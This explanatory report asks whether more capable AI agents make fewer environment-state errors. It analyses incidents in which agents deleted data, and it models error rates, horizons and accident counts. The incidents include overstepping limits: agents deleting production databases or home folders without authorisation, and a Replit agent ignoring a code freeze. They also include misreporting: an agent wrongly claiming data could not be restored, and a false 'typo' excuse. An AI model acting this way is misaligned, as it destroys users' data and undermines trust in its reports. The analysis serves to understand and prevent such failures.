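# Whether more capable AI agents make fewer environment-state errors over long tasks

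## What environment-state errors are and what is disputed about them

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly issues commands to a computer system and reads the results until a task is finished. Companies use agents to write software, run servers and manage databases. An environment-state error is an action based on a wrong assumption about the system's current state, such as which files, machines or databases a command will affect. Many of these errors are trivial, but some lead to destructive actions, which delete or corrupt data or services that the user wanted to keep. For example, an agent might wipe a production database, the live one that customers depend on, after mistaking it for a test copy.

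People who build and study agents disagree about whether better models will make such accidents rarer. Optimists expect that they will, because keeping track of a system is part of working in it competently. Critics expect more competent agents to be given longer tasks with less supervision, which would create more chances for accidents.

### The agent loop

For example, a developer might tell an agent to clear out the test folder. The agent's language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, runs any commands in that text, returns the output and enforces the permissions the developer has set. The model first requests a list of folders, and the harness returns `app`, `shared` and `test-data`. This list is the observation. The model's belief, based on that list, is that `test-data` is the folder the developer meant and that its contents are disposable. The action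 is a command that deletes everything in the folder, and the changed state is the disk with that folder now empty. One such cycle is a step, and a run is all the steps from the instruction to the last action.

Nothing in the list showed that the contents were disposable. A colleague might keep the only copy of last year's survey in `test-data`, or the name might be a link to a folder the whole team uses. In either case, the same command would be destructive, and the agent would have no warning.

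This gap between the system and what the agent has seen of it exists at every step. *PABU* (2026), a paper on how agents track their own progress, models it as a partially observable decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. The environment has a true state that the agent never sees, so the agent estimates it from partial observations and the record of its past actions, then uses the estimate to choose its next action. "Belief" here means only this estimate and implies nothing about whether models have minds.

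Most agents don't store their beliefs about the environment separately. In the usual design, as *Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes it, a program runs the model repeatedly on a growing text log of actions and observations. The agent's belief about the folder is whatever the model infers from that log when it writes the next command. *EvoBelief* (2026) proposes storing beliefs outside the model, in a record of the present situation, which the program resets after each episode, and a lasting record of how the environment responds to actions. This split helps in analyzing accidents because an agent can identify every folder correctly and still be wrong about what its delete command does when it meets a link. Either kind of error makes the agent wrong about which files will disappear.

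### Four sources of false belief

The simplest cause of these errors is that the agent never checks the environment. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' failures into seven categories and gives an example of this kind. An agent has to change the permissions on every file except the user's own, and it assumes which files are the user's without checking who owns them. In the invented case, the agent could have checked by opening the folder before emptying it.

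An agent can also check the environment but misread or ignore the output. Wang and colleagues describe a command that fails because the agent lacks permission. The agent misses the error message and issues further commands that depend on a change that never happened. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) uses "belief inertia" for a related fault in agents that act in simulated physical environments. Such an agent predicts what its action will do, observes something that contradicts the prediction, and acts on the prediction anyway.

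An agent can also act on an observation that was accurate but is now out of date. For example, the agent lists the folder's contents at nine o'clock, a colleague moves the survey into it at ten, and the agent deletes the contents at eleven. Commonly, somebody renames the columns in a database and the agent keeps writing queries with the old column names.

Finally, the agent may lose a fact it once had. A model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context. When the log outgrows that limit, the harness drops or summarises the earlier parts. Suppose the agent finds at step 3 that `test-data` is a link to a shared folder, but the summary at step 200 records only that it has identified the test folder. The agent no longer knows that the folder is shared, and it has no reason to look again because, according to the summary, it has already identified the folder.

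A better model helps with some of the four more than others. Reading error messages properly depends directly on the model's ability. Avoiding a stale observation requires a fresh check immediately before the deletion, however well the agent understood the first one. Whether the fact is lost depends as much on the harness as on the model, because the harness controls when the log is shortened and may control what is kept.

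### State errors, overreach and bad planning

An agent can take a destructive action without holding a false belief. Overreach is an action beyond what the user authorised, whether or not the agent's beliefs are correct. For example, an agent that correctly identifies `shared` as the team's live folder and deletes it anyway to free disk space has overreached without making an environment-state error.

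A planning error is different again, because an agent can have its facts right and full permission to act, and still choose a bad order. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as deciding what steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. In one example from Wang and colleagues, an agent moving a database to a new system deletes the backup before the transfer is complete, which it could do even if it knew what the backup was.

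Developers make much the same distinction between overreach and state errors. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about a system that screens the actions of the company's coding agent, separates "overeager behavior" from "honest mistakes". An overeager agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve. An agent that makes an honest mistake misjudges the "blast radius", the range of things that an action will affect, for instance by taking a shared resource for one that exists only for testing. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI also used "honest mistake" to describe cases in which GPT-5.6 deleted a user's home folder while trying to set up a temporary one.

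In practice, one action is often both an error about the environment and a breach of permission. In one case from Anthropic's post, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. If that job belonged to somebody else, the agent was wrong about who owned it and also exceeded its authority, since the user had given permission to cancel only one particular job. The two faults overlap because people authorise actions on a target that they describe in words ("my job", "the test folder"), so an agent that is wrong about which thing fits the description will usually exceed its permission too. After an agent deleted the production data of the company PocketOS, it wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying" and had acted "without being asked", as quoted in Live Science's *'I violated every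 principle I was given'*. The deletion fits both descriptions, although the agent's statement is poor evidence of what caused it, since it is only more text from the model.

Because of this overlap, counting destructive actions can't establish why newer agents might delete fewer things. They may be tracking the state of the system better, or they may just be more reluctant to delete without asking.

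### The argument that better models will make fewer errors

Tracking state is a central part of an agent's capability. To finish a long programming task, an agent has to know which files it has changed, which machine it is working on and which tests have passed. An agent that loses track of these things tends to fail the task, so training that rewards finished tasks should also reward accurate beliefs. Listing a folder also takes far less work than restoring it, and a more capable model should be better at recognising when a check is worthwhile.

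Small improvements in per-step accuracy can greatly lengthen the runs an agent completes without error. If the error rate falls from one step in a hundred to one in a thousand, the length of run that an agent completes without error half the time rises from about 70 steps to about 700. Sinha and colleagues point out that people usually use the same arithmetic to conclude that a long enough run will fail, because every step carries some risk. The calculation assumes a constant error rate, independent steps and no recovery from mistakes. Optimists can regard the last assumption as too harsh, since an agent that notices its mistake before running the delete command does no damage.

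No published source clearly defends the full claim that destructive state errors will fade as models improve. The closest support comes from Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, in which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define a mistake as harm that the AI system did not know it would cause. They attribute mistakes to a lack of capabilities or information, and conclude that a major part of the remedy is "simply to make AI systems more capable". But they are writing about harm on the scale of humanity, which is far greater than the loss of a company database, and they set mistakes aside partly because they expect ordinary safety engineering to contain them. They also warn that the potential harm from mistakes grows as systems act more on the world.

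Their phrase "or information" also matters, because even a capable agent can't find a missing fact if it has no access to any source that contains it. Shah and colleagues give the example of hospital staff who pass on key information by word of mouth, so a system that reads only the digital records misses it. The available evidence can also be misleading. According to Fortune (2026), a setup mistake on a developer's new laptop caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete.

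Others defend the compounding part of the argument. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI at work, argues in *Real AI Agents and Real Work* (One Useful Thing, 2025) that small increases in accuracy greatly expand what agents can do, and that the newest reasoning models correct themselves. Ben Hylak, in the essay *accumulated drift*, also argues that small reductions in error have outsized benefits. Both are explaining why agents now finish long tasks. Finishing more tasks doesn't necessarily mean destroying less along the way, because a test that checks only the requested result will pass an agent that also deleted something else.

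### The argument that errors will multiply anyway

Critics can accept that more capable agents make fewer errors per step and still expect more accidents. When an agent becomes more reliable, people give it longer tasks and more powerful credentials, run more copies of it, and review less of its work. Longer tasks and more copies increase exposure, the number of state-changing steps that agents take across all their runs. If exposure grows faster than the error rate falls, the number of accidents rises even though each step is safer than before. Wider access also makes accidents more severe, because a false belief that would once have led an agent to empty a folder on a laptop can now lead it to damage a company's servers.

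Anthropic made this argument in April 2026 in the system card, a safety report, for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company called the model its best-aligned to date and also likely its greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who may endanger clients more than a careless novice would because clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs and follow the guide to more dangerous places. Anthropic added that better models often choose methods that an average user finds hard to follow, and that people are tempted to oversee them less closely because they are useful. The argument covers more than state errors, but it explicitly includes dangerous misunderstandings of what a user asked for. It is somewhat more credible from Anthropic than from a rival or a campaigner, because a developer gains little by telling customers that its best-aligned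 model may be its riskiest.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) likewise start by observing that people entrust more capable systems with more consequential tasks, which makes failures more severe. They expect AI to sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, and think it is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

Other work disputes that capability brings reliability at all. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that consistency, robustness, predictability and limited harm are distinct from raw ability, and that improving capability does not automatically improve them. *Belief-State Engine* goes further and blames the design of agents. It argues that a text log is not a proper summary of what the history implies about the present, and that no amount of reasoning over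 raw text will supply one. That is probably too strong, since the paper is proposing the component it finds missing, and a good enough model might reconstruct the state from the log well enough for most purposes. However, a stronger model in the same harness would still lack that component.

Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had an answer for people who recommend a better model. Futurism quoted him as writing that his company was already "running the best model the industry sells". His case shows that a leading model can make an environment-state error, but not whether leading models make such errors less often than earlier models did.

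### What "fewer errors" can mean

Much of the disagreement arises because people count errors differently. Errors can become rarer per step, per run, per unit of work or in total, and a fall in one measure doesn't guarantee a fall in the others. The invented figures below compare an older agent that handles short chores with a newer one that is five times as reliable at each step and takes on whole days of work. Work is measured by the time a human expert would need for it.

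| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per step | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Steps per run | 20 | 400 |
| Errors per run | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Expert hours of work per run | 0.25 | 8 |
| Errors per expert hour of work | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Runs per day | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors per day | 2 | 80 |

The newer agent makes fewer errors per step and per hour of work but more per run and per day, so an optimist and a critic could each accurately cite this table to support their view.

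Each measure suits a different purpose. The rate per step comes closest to describing the model, but harmless steps can dilute it. An agent that adds ten harmless look-ups before every deletion lowers its rate even if it deletes the wrong thing just as often. Counting only state-changing steps avoids this. The rate per run matters to someone leaving an agent unattended overnight, though it makes agents that take on longer tasks look worse. The rate per unit of work is the fairest comparison for a company deciding whether to give a job to an agent or an employee. Other industries set their limits in a similar way; Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The total number of errors matters to insurers and people whose data is lost, and it depends on how many people use agents as well as on how good the agents are.

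None of the four reflects how bad an error is, and deleting one customer database may matter more than deleting eighty scratch files in a day. Rabanser and colleagues therefore give separate scores for how often an agent breaks a constraint and how much harm follows when it does.

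## How wrong beliefs led agents to destroy data

In the best-documented accidents, agents held one of three kinds of false belief. Some misjudged how much else a change to a resource would affect. Others were wrong about which location on the disk a file or folder path pointed to. The rest mistook one object for another, such as a user's own folder for a misplaced backup.

### The storage volume at PocketOS

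On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes, when it found mismatched login credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway. It looked for a token, a string of characters that gives a program access to an online service, and found one in an unrelated file. It then sent Railway a one-line request to delete the volume. The volume held the live customer data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

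The agent apparently believed that the volume belonged only to staging. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume. This explanation, which press reports called a confession, is only text that the model generated after the deletion.

The agent's actions are better evidence of what it believed. It was trying to repair staging, and deleting the live database would not have helped, so it probably didn't know that the volume held live data. It may also never have considered which environment the volume belonged to. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that an agent often doesn't know that production and staging differ, or has a wrong model of the difference, which allows for both possibilities.

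The agent had the volume's ID and a token for the whole account, so it could probably have asked Railway which services used the volume. It could also have read in Railway's developer documentation that the deletion command permanently deletes a volume. A Railway employee quoted that warning in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about another customer's deletion eleven days earlier. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but a deletion requested directly by a program took effect at once.

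Crane was wrong about the token's scope too. PocketOS had created it to manage web addresses, and Crane didn't know that it could also delete storage. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the levels of access obvious. Railway also kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so Crane at first had to restore the business from a three-month-old copy. Railway, which keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, later recovered all the data.

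### The redefined home folder

Paths can contain abbreviations, which the shell (the program that carries out typed commands) replaces with full paths before it runs a command. One is `$HOME`, which stands for the user's home folder, where most people keep their documents, photos and projects. `$HOME` is a variable, so a command can change what it stands for. Programmers sometimes point it at an empty temporary folder before a test, so that the test's files don't mix with the user's own.

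In July 2026 several users reported that OpenAI's new model GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files. According to a statement by Sottiaux that Willison reproduced, the most common cause was that the model tried to redefine `$HOME` as a temporary folder and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This happened mainly when users had given Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access to the machine without its usual protections. The statement doesn't explain how the redefinition failed. One possible reason is that many harnesses run each command in a new shell session, so a variable set in one session is lost in the next. The invented example below shows this for a user called Sam.

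| Command | Effect | What the agent believes `$HOME` is | What `$HOME` is |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mkdir /tmp/scratch` | Creates an empty temporary folder | `/Users/sam` | `/Users/sam` |
| `export HOME=/tmp/scratch` | Points `$HOME` at the temporary folder | `/tmp/scratch` | `/tmp/scratch` |
| None: the harness opens a new session | Restores the original value | `/tmp/scratch` | `/Users/sam` |
| `rm -rf "$HOME"` | Deletes the folder and everything in it, without asking | `/tmp/scratch` | `/Users/sam` |

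The last command would have been harmless in the session where the agent changed the variable, but in the new session it deletes everything in Sam's home directory. The agent could have first run `echo $HOME`, which only prints the current value. It could also have used a separate variable for the temporary folder, such as `$SCRATCH`. If the new session had lost that setting, `$SCRATCH` would have been empty and the command would have deleted nothing.

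The best-known victim was Matt Shumer, a technology investor who heads an AI company. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, Shumer asked for a cleanup, and a second agent assigned to review the work got the value of `$HOME` wrong and ran the delete command on the real folder. Shumer stopped it after it deleted most of the files.

A safety check also led to data loss in August 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude Fable for a script to clear up the temporary files that agents leave behind. Fable started a review of its own script. Anthropic's harness flagged the work as risky and switched to less capable models, ending with Claude Opus 4.8, which ran the safety test. The test code used one variable name for two things, and the cleanup deleted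 the home folder. Guillemot recovered most of the data. In both cases, people or models added a review to make the work safer, but the reviewing agent could also delete files, so the review itself created a risk of data loss.

### A folder named "~" and a folder full of links

The character `~` is another abbreviation for the home folder, but a folder can also be named `~`. Docker, a company that sells software for isolating programs from the rest of a machine, describes a bug report of 28 November 2025 about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent had created a folder named `~` by mistake and ran `rm -rf ~` to remove it, but the shell replaced `~` with the path of the user's home folder before passing it to the delete program. Running `rm -rf "./~"` would have removed only the stray folder, and running `echo ~` first would have shown that `~` referred to the home folder.

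This agent was right that the disk held a folder nobody needed, but wrong about how the shell would read the folder's name. Willison (2025) quoted a command from a similar accident that December, which listed three project folders for deletion, followed by `~/`. The last item might have been a slip, or another attempt to remove a folder with that name. The explanation Willison quoted came from Claude, but Claude was reading a log of the command, so anyone with the log could check it.

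In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files through Windows junctions, which are links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The developer had asked the agent to repair software that analyses stock options, and had told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the first ten of eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a test copy of the project.

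Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the fullest account of the failure. The agent found that the existing script couldn't update the copy in place, so it wrote a script to delete the old copy first. The copy contained 614 junctions (links) to the working files. The agent's script left the junctions in place but followed them and deleted the files they led to. It deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, and only 7,332 of them belonged to the old copy.

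The ordinary Windows command for listing a folder labels junctions and shows where they lead, so listing the copy's subfolders would have revealed the problem. The deletion also damaged Git, the program that stored the project's earlier versions. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. Antipov identifies the agent as Claude Code but doesn't say which model it was running.

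The agent noticed its mistake and told the developer to stop and read its message, but by then the script had finished. If a script is based on a false belief, the mistake affects every file the script touches. The agent sees no result until the script ends, and noticing a deletion then helps only if someone can undo it.

Smaller path errors can have similar results. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* describes how one misplaced backslash caused a script meant to clear temporary folders to erase a whole drive. Redirected folders may also have caused a loss described in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's user forum. The user had moved the standard Downloads and Documents folders to a second drive and lost about 240 GB there while Codex was running GPT-5.4.

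### Taking one thing for another

In August 2026 a developer asked Claude Opus 5 to back up a Windows computer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent believed it had put the backup in the wrong place and deleted the user's profile folder, thinking it was the misplaced copy. The agent seems to have used a Unix-style shell, which writes `C:\Users\` as `/c/Users/`, and mistaken the unfamiliar path for a different location. Listing the folder's contents would have shown the user's files.

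Afterwards the agent wrote "Sorry, typo." If Tom's Hardware is right about the cause, that explanation was false, because the agent typed the path it intended but was wrong about what the path referred to. This apology and the long statement at PocketOS are equally weak evidence of what went wrong, though the long statement sounds far more candid.

Mistaken identity may explain another loss in the same month as Shumer's. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, reports that the developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database after GPT-5.6 Sol ran "destructive integration tests" without being asked. Such tests commonly empty a database and refill it with sample data, which is safe on a test database. The agent may have thought the tests would connect to one. Or it may simply have gone beyond the request, which OpenAI had found GPT-5.6 more inclined to do than its predecessor. Outsiders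 can't tell which without the log.

### Replit and the ignored freeze

The main cause of an accident at Replit, a company that offers an agent for building apps, was instead that the agent disobeyed an instruction. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with the agent and had told it to change nothing without permission. It ran a database command anyway and wiped the production records of more than a thousand executives and companies. The agent later told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, but he tried and succeeded.

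A false belief may have contributed. The agent wrote that it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty, which could mean it thought the database had no data to lose. This evidence is again only the agent's later account. But the freeze prohibited every change, so following it would have prevented the damage whatever the agent believed about the database.

Following instructions more closely would not have helped in the same way with the junctions or the folder named `~`. Claude Code was trying to delete an old copy in one case and a stray folder in the other, and both were fine to delete. PocketOS falls between these cases and Replit, because the agent would probably have spared the data if it had either obeyed the project's rules against destructive commands or known what the volume held.

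### Knowledge, care and information

In most of these cases, the agents seem to have written the commands without applying what they knew, so more knowledge would probably have made little difference. Programming manuals explain `~`, `$HOME` and the two ways of writing a Windows path, and a leading model can usually explain them correctly when asked. Junctions are a partial exception, because some delete commands follow links and others don't, so an agent writing its own script has to know how its chosen command behaves.

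An agent that always checked its target immediately before deleting anything would have avoided nearly all of these losses. Printing a variable or listing a folder would have shown the agent that its belief was wrong. This supports the optimists, because it means that few of the losses were unavoidable.

However, an agent that checks only when it is unsure would not have been safe. At PocketOS the agent was repairing staging, so it was natural to assume the volume belonged to staging. With the junctions, ten jobs had succeeded, so the agent had no reason to expect the eleventh to be different. A better model might recognise more of these situations, or it might be more confident in the same wrong assumption. Checking before every deletion avoids this problem, but the check has to be a fixed habit of the agent or a rule in the harness.

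Missing information mattered most at PocketOS, where it mainly affected people's decisions. Crane would not have stored the token where the agent found it if Railway had made clear what the token could do. The agent could probably have found out what the volume was for, but Crane would still not have known the token's powers, however skilled the agent was.

### What incident reports cannot show

These cases establish that agents running recent models destroy data because of false beliefs, and they show how. They can't show how often, because nobody has published the number of deletions that went well. If reported accidents rose from 10 one year to 30 the next while agents carried out ten times as many deletions, the accident rate would have fallen by 70%, but a reader who saw only the accident counts would conclude that agents had become more dangerous.

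Reporting also depends on how many people use a product and how much attention it gets. Shumer's first post had 4.5 million views, according to one article in the AI Incident Database's entry on Shumer. Publicity like that makes other users more likely to describe their own losses and journalists more likely to write about them. All four articles in the entry were written after Shumer's post. Such a database will probably never include cases where a user quietly restores a folder from a backup, or where an agent checks its target and stops in time.

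The same problem affects comparisons between models. it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* quotes Lemos as writing that this had never happened "with any other model, ever". One user's experience is too small a sample to show that GPT-5.6 Sol was worse than earlier models. Flagship models appear often in these stories, but this doesn't show that capability makes agents careless, because developers give those models much of their most demanding work.

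The causes are uncertain too, because most accounts come from one side. Crane had lost data and blamed two suppliers, Railway was defending its product, and OpenAI was explaining its own model's behaviour. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the junction case rests on a single Reddit post, since deleted. Another developer publicly blamed Claude Code for repeatedly wiping unsaved changes to a project, then found that the cause was a tool they had written and left running.

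Records compiled from press reports can introduce errors. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a summary labelled as AI-generated, classifies the accident partly under real estate, although PocketOS mainly serves car rental firms. It also gives the length of the outage as 30 hours, a figure that probably comes from Crane's complaint that Railway still couldn't say, 30 hours later, whether it could recover the data.

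AI developers are much better placed to calculate a rate, because they can see how often their agents run and examine logs of reported failures. Sottiaux wrote that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports", but didn't say how many times GPT-5.6 had deleted files correctly.

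## How a rate per step becomes a number of accidents

The number of accidents to expect from AI agents depends on how often they act on a false belief, how many steps they take, how many of their errors someone catches in time, and how much damage the rest do. If a developer published only the error rate, readers could not predict the number of accidents from it. A short formula combines these quantities and shows when a lower error rate means fewer accidents.

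### The chance of a run without errors

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, it gets n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, a run of 10 steps has no errors about 90% of the time, and a run of 100 steps about 37% of the time.

The formula also works backwards. To find how long a run can be if the agent is to finish it without error with some chosen probability s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), so the length is:

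Hₛ = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha and colleagues call this the horizon length. The table shows it for three levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy per step | Errors | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

The 50% column supports the optimists' argument that small gains in accuracy per step greatly lengthen runs. When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Sinha and colleagues point out that the length of task agents can finish may therefore keep doubling even as the gains per step shrink.

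As the 99% column shows, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing 6,931 steps without error has a 99% chance only on tasks of about 100 steps or fewer.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) describes a test to which the formula should apply well. A model had to compute MD5, a kind of digital fingerprint of a text, through 196 tool calls, each of which depended on earlier results. At 99% accuracy per call, the formula predicts success about 14% of the time. The open model gpt-oss-120b finished 34 runs with one provider and got the right answer in 21, which implies about one fatal error per 400 calls. Another 71 runs with that provider never produced an answer. Counting them all as failures would imply one fatal error per 120 calls, but this is too harsh because some were development runs that the researchers aborted. The estimated error rate per step can therefore change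 threefold depending on what counts as a failure.

### The expected number of accidents

To get from errors to accidents, multiply five quantities:

Expected accidents = N × n × q × (1 − r) × d

N is the number of runs, and n is the number of state-changing steps in each. q is the chance that such a step is based on a false belief. r is the share of the resulting errors that the agent, the harness or a person catches in time, and d is the share of the uncaught errors that do irreversible damage. The figures below are invented.

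| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per month (N) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| State-changing steps per run (n) | 100 | 2,000 |
| Chance of a false belief per step (q) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Errors per run (n × q) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Errors per month | 100 | 2,000 |
| Share caught in time (r) | 80% | 80% |
| Share of the rest that do irreversible damage (d) | 10% | 10% |
| Accidents per month | 2 | 40 |

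The newer agent makes a tenth as many errors per step, but its runs are twenty times as long, so it makes twice as many errors per run. With ten times as many runs, it causes twenty times as many accidents.

The number of accidents falls only if the rate of damaging errors per step, q × (1 − r) × d, falls by a larger factor than exposure (N × n) rises. Exposure here rises 200-fold, and the better model offsets only a factor of ten. Offsetting the remaining factor of 20 would require catching more errors or limiting their damage. For example, raising the share caught from 80% to 99% would cut uncaught errors twentyfold and bring accidents back to two a month. If exposure doubles every six months, the rate of damaging errors has to halve in less than six months for the number of accidents to fall.

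Unlike pⁿ, this formula doesn't require errors to be independent. Averages add up even when errors cluster, so the formula gives the right total as long as q, r and d are the true averages. The total can still be wrong if someone changes one quantity and assumes the others will stay the same. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026), which separates the chance of a failure from the harm that follows, gives one reason. A more automated system handles more decisions, and these may expose kinds of failure nobody had seen before. In the invented example, the newer agent's q might be 1 in 10,000 on the old chores and much higher on the new 2,000-step tasks.

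If the error rate per step is small and constant, doubling the number of steps doubles the expected number of errors but slightly less than doubles the chance of at least one, because some of the longer runs contain two errors. At 1 error in 1,000 steps, that chance is 9.5% for 100 steps and 18.1% for 200. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) states that when the risk per step is small, doubling the steps before a review more than doubles the chance of at least one harmful action, which is incorrect if the rate is constant.

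### Giving better agents longer tasks

If users always give an agent tasks as long as its 50% horizon, half of its runs will fail by definition, however good the model is. That horizon is 69 steps for an agent with 99% accuracy per step and 6,931 steps for one with 99.99% accuracy.

The better agent does a hundred times as much work per failure, so a company with a fixed amount of work would see a hundredth as many failures. If the company kept the number of runs the same but made the tasks a hundred times as long, it would see as many failures as before. If it also started more runs, it would see more failures.

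Most failed runs don't destroy anything. But if destructive errors stay a constant share of failures, the number of accidents per run stays constant too.

Few users would knowingly accept a 50% failure rate for work on a production database. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, warns that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. A user who always chose the longest task with a 98% chance of success would still see a 2% failure rate after every improvement in the model, because the tasks would get longer as accuracy rose. Users get the full gain in reliability only if they keep assigning the same tasks. On a fixed 100-step chore, raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.99% cuts the failure rate from 63% to 1%.

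### Ord's half-life model

METR times or estimates how long human experts need for a set of tasks, then records how often agents succeed at them. Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a constant hazard rate could explain the results. The hazard rate is the chance that an agent fails during the next minute of a task, given that it hasn't failed yet. These minutes measure how long a human expert would need for the task, not how long the agent runs.

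If the hazard is constant, the agent's chance of success falls exponentially with the length of the task, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. More generally, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

This is the pⁿ formula with minutes in place of steps, and the horizons have the same ratios. The horizon for success probability p is ln(p) / ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon is about 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/69 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/693. Each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten.

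Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any part fails the whole, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. The fit was rough. The model predicts that an agent's 50% horizon is 3.1 times as long as its 80% horizon, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found it to be four to six times as long.

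In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had used the Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, that describes how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. The estimates for agents clustered around 0.6. For a given 50% horizon, a lower k means an agent does better on very long tasks but worse on short ones, so high reliability is even harder to reach than the half-life model implies.

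The table compares three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours. METR's curve is logistic, and the table gives it a slope of 1, which makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon.

| Chance of success | Half-life model | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's logistic curve, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2 h 35 min | 1 h 13 min | 2 hours |
| 90% | 1 h 13 min | 21 min | 53 min |
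| 99% | 7 min | 25 seconds | 5 min |

In a further analysis, METR (March 2026) tested several curves on tasks left out of the fitting, and the Weibull and most of the logistic versions did about equally well. These curves differ most at high reliability, where there is too little data to choose between them. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with well under 1% of them faulty. Destroying data once in 10,000 runs would be a far lower failure rate than the 1% that this horizon allows, so nobody can work out the rate of such accidents from a published time horizon.

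The curves also don't show that an agent becomes safer as it gets further into a task. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent succeeds at 90% of the easy one-hour tasks and 30% of the hard ones, or 60% overall. On two-hour tasks, its success rates are 81% and 9%, or 45% overall. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, the overall two-hour rate would be 36% (60% squared), so someone who saw only the overall figures might wrongly conclude that the hazard falls in the second hour.

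Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of constant hazards can produce METR's logistic curve exactly whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was in METR's original results. Hazards that rise during each task can produce the same curve. The difference matters in practice because users can reduce accidents by splitting a long run into shorter ones if the hazard rises.

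### When the assumptions fail

The pⁿ formula assumes that steps are independent. If errors cluster, it underestimates how many runs will have none. Suppose 100 runs of 100 steps contain 100 errors in total. If the errors fall at random, about 37 runs will have none. If they come in bursts of five, at least 80 runs will have none. Both cases have the same total number of errors, so clustering doesn't change the expected number of accidents unless it also changes how many errors are caught or how much damage they do.

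Often, though, one error causes others, and this does raise the total. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) uses the lasting effects of errors to explain why some models' success falls faster than pⁿ predicts. One model succeeded at 22% of long tasks, when its results on short ones predicted 33%. But on average, the ten models tested did better than predicted. They succeeded at 76% of short tasks and 50.5% of long ones, for which the same rough calculation predicts about 34%.

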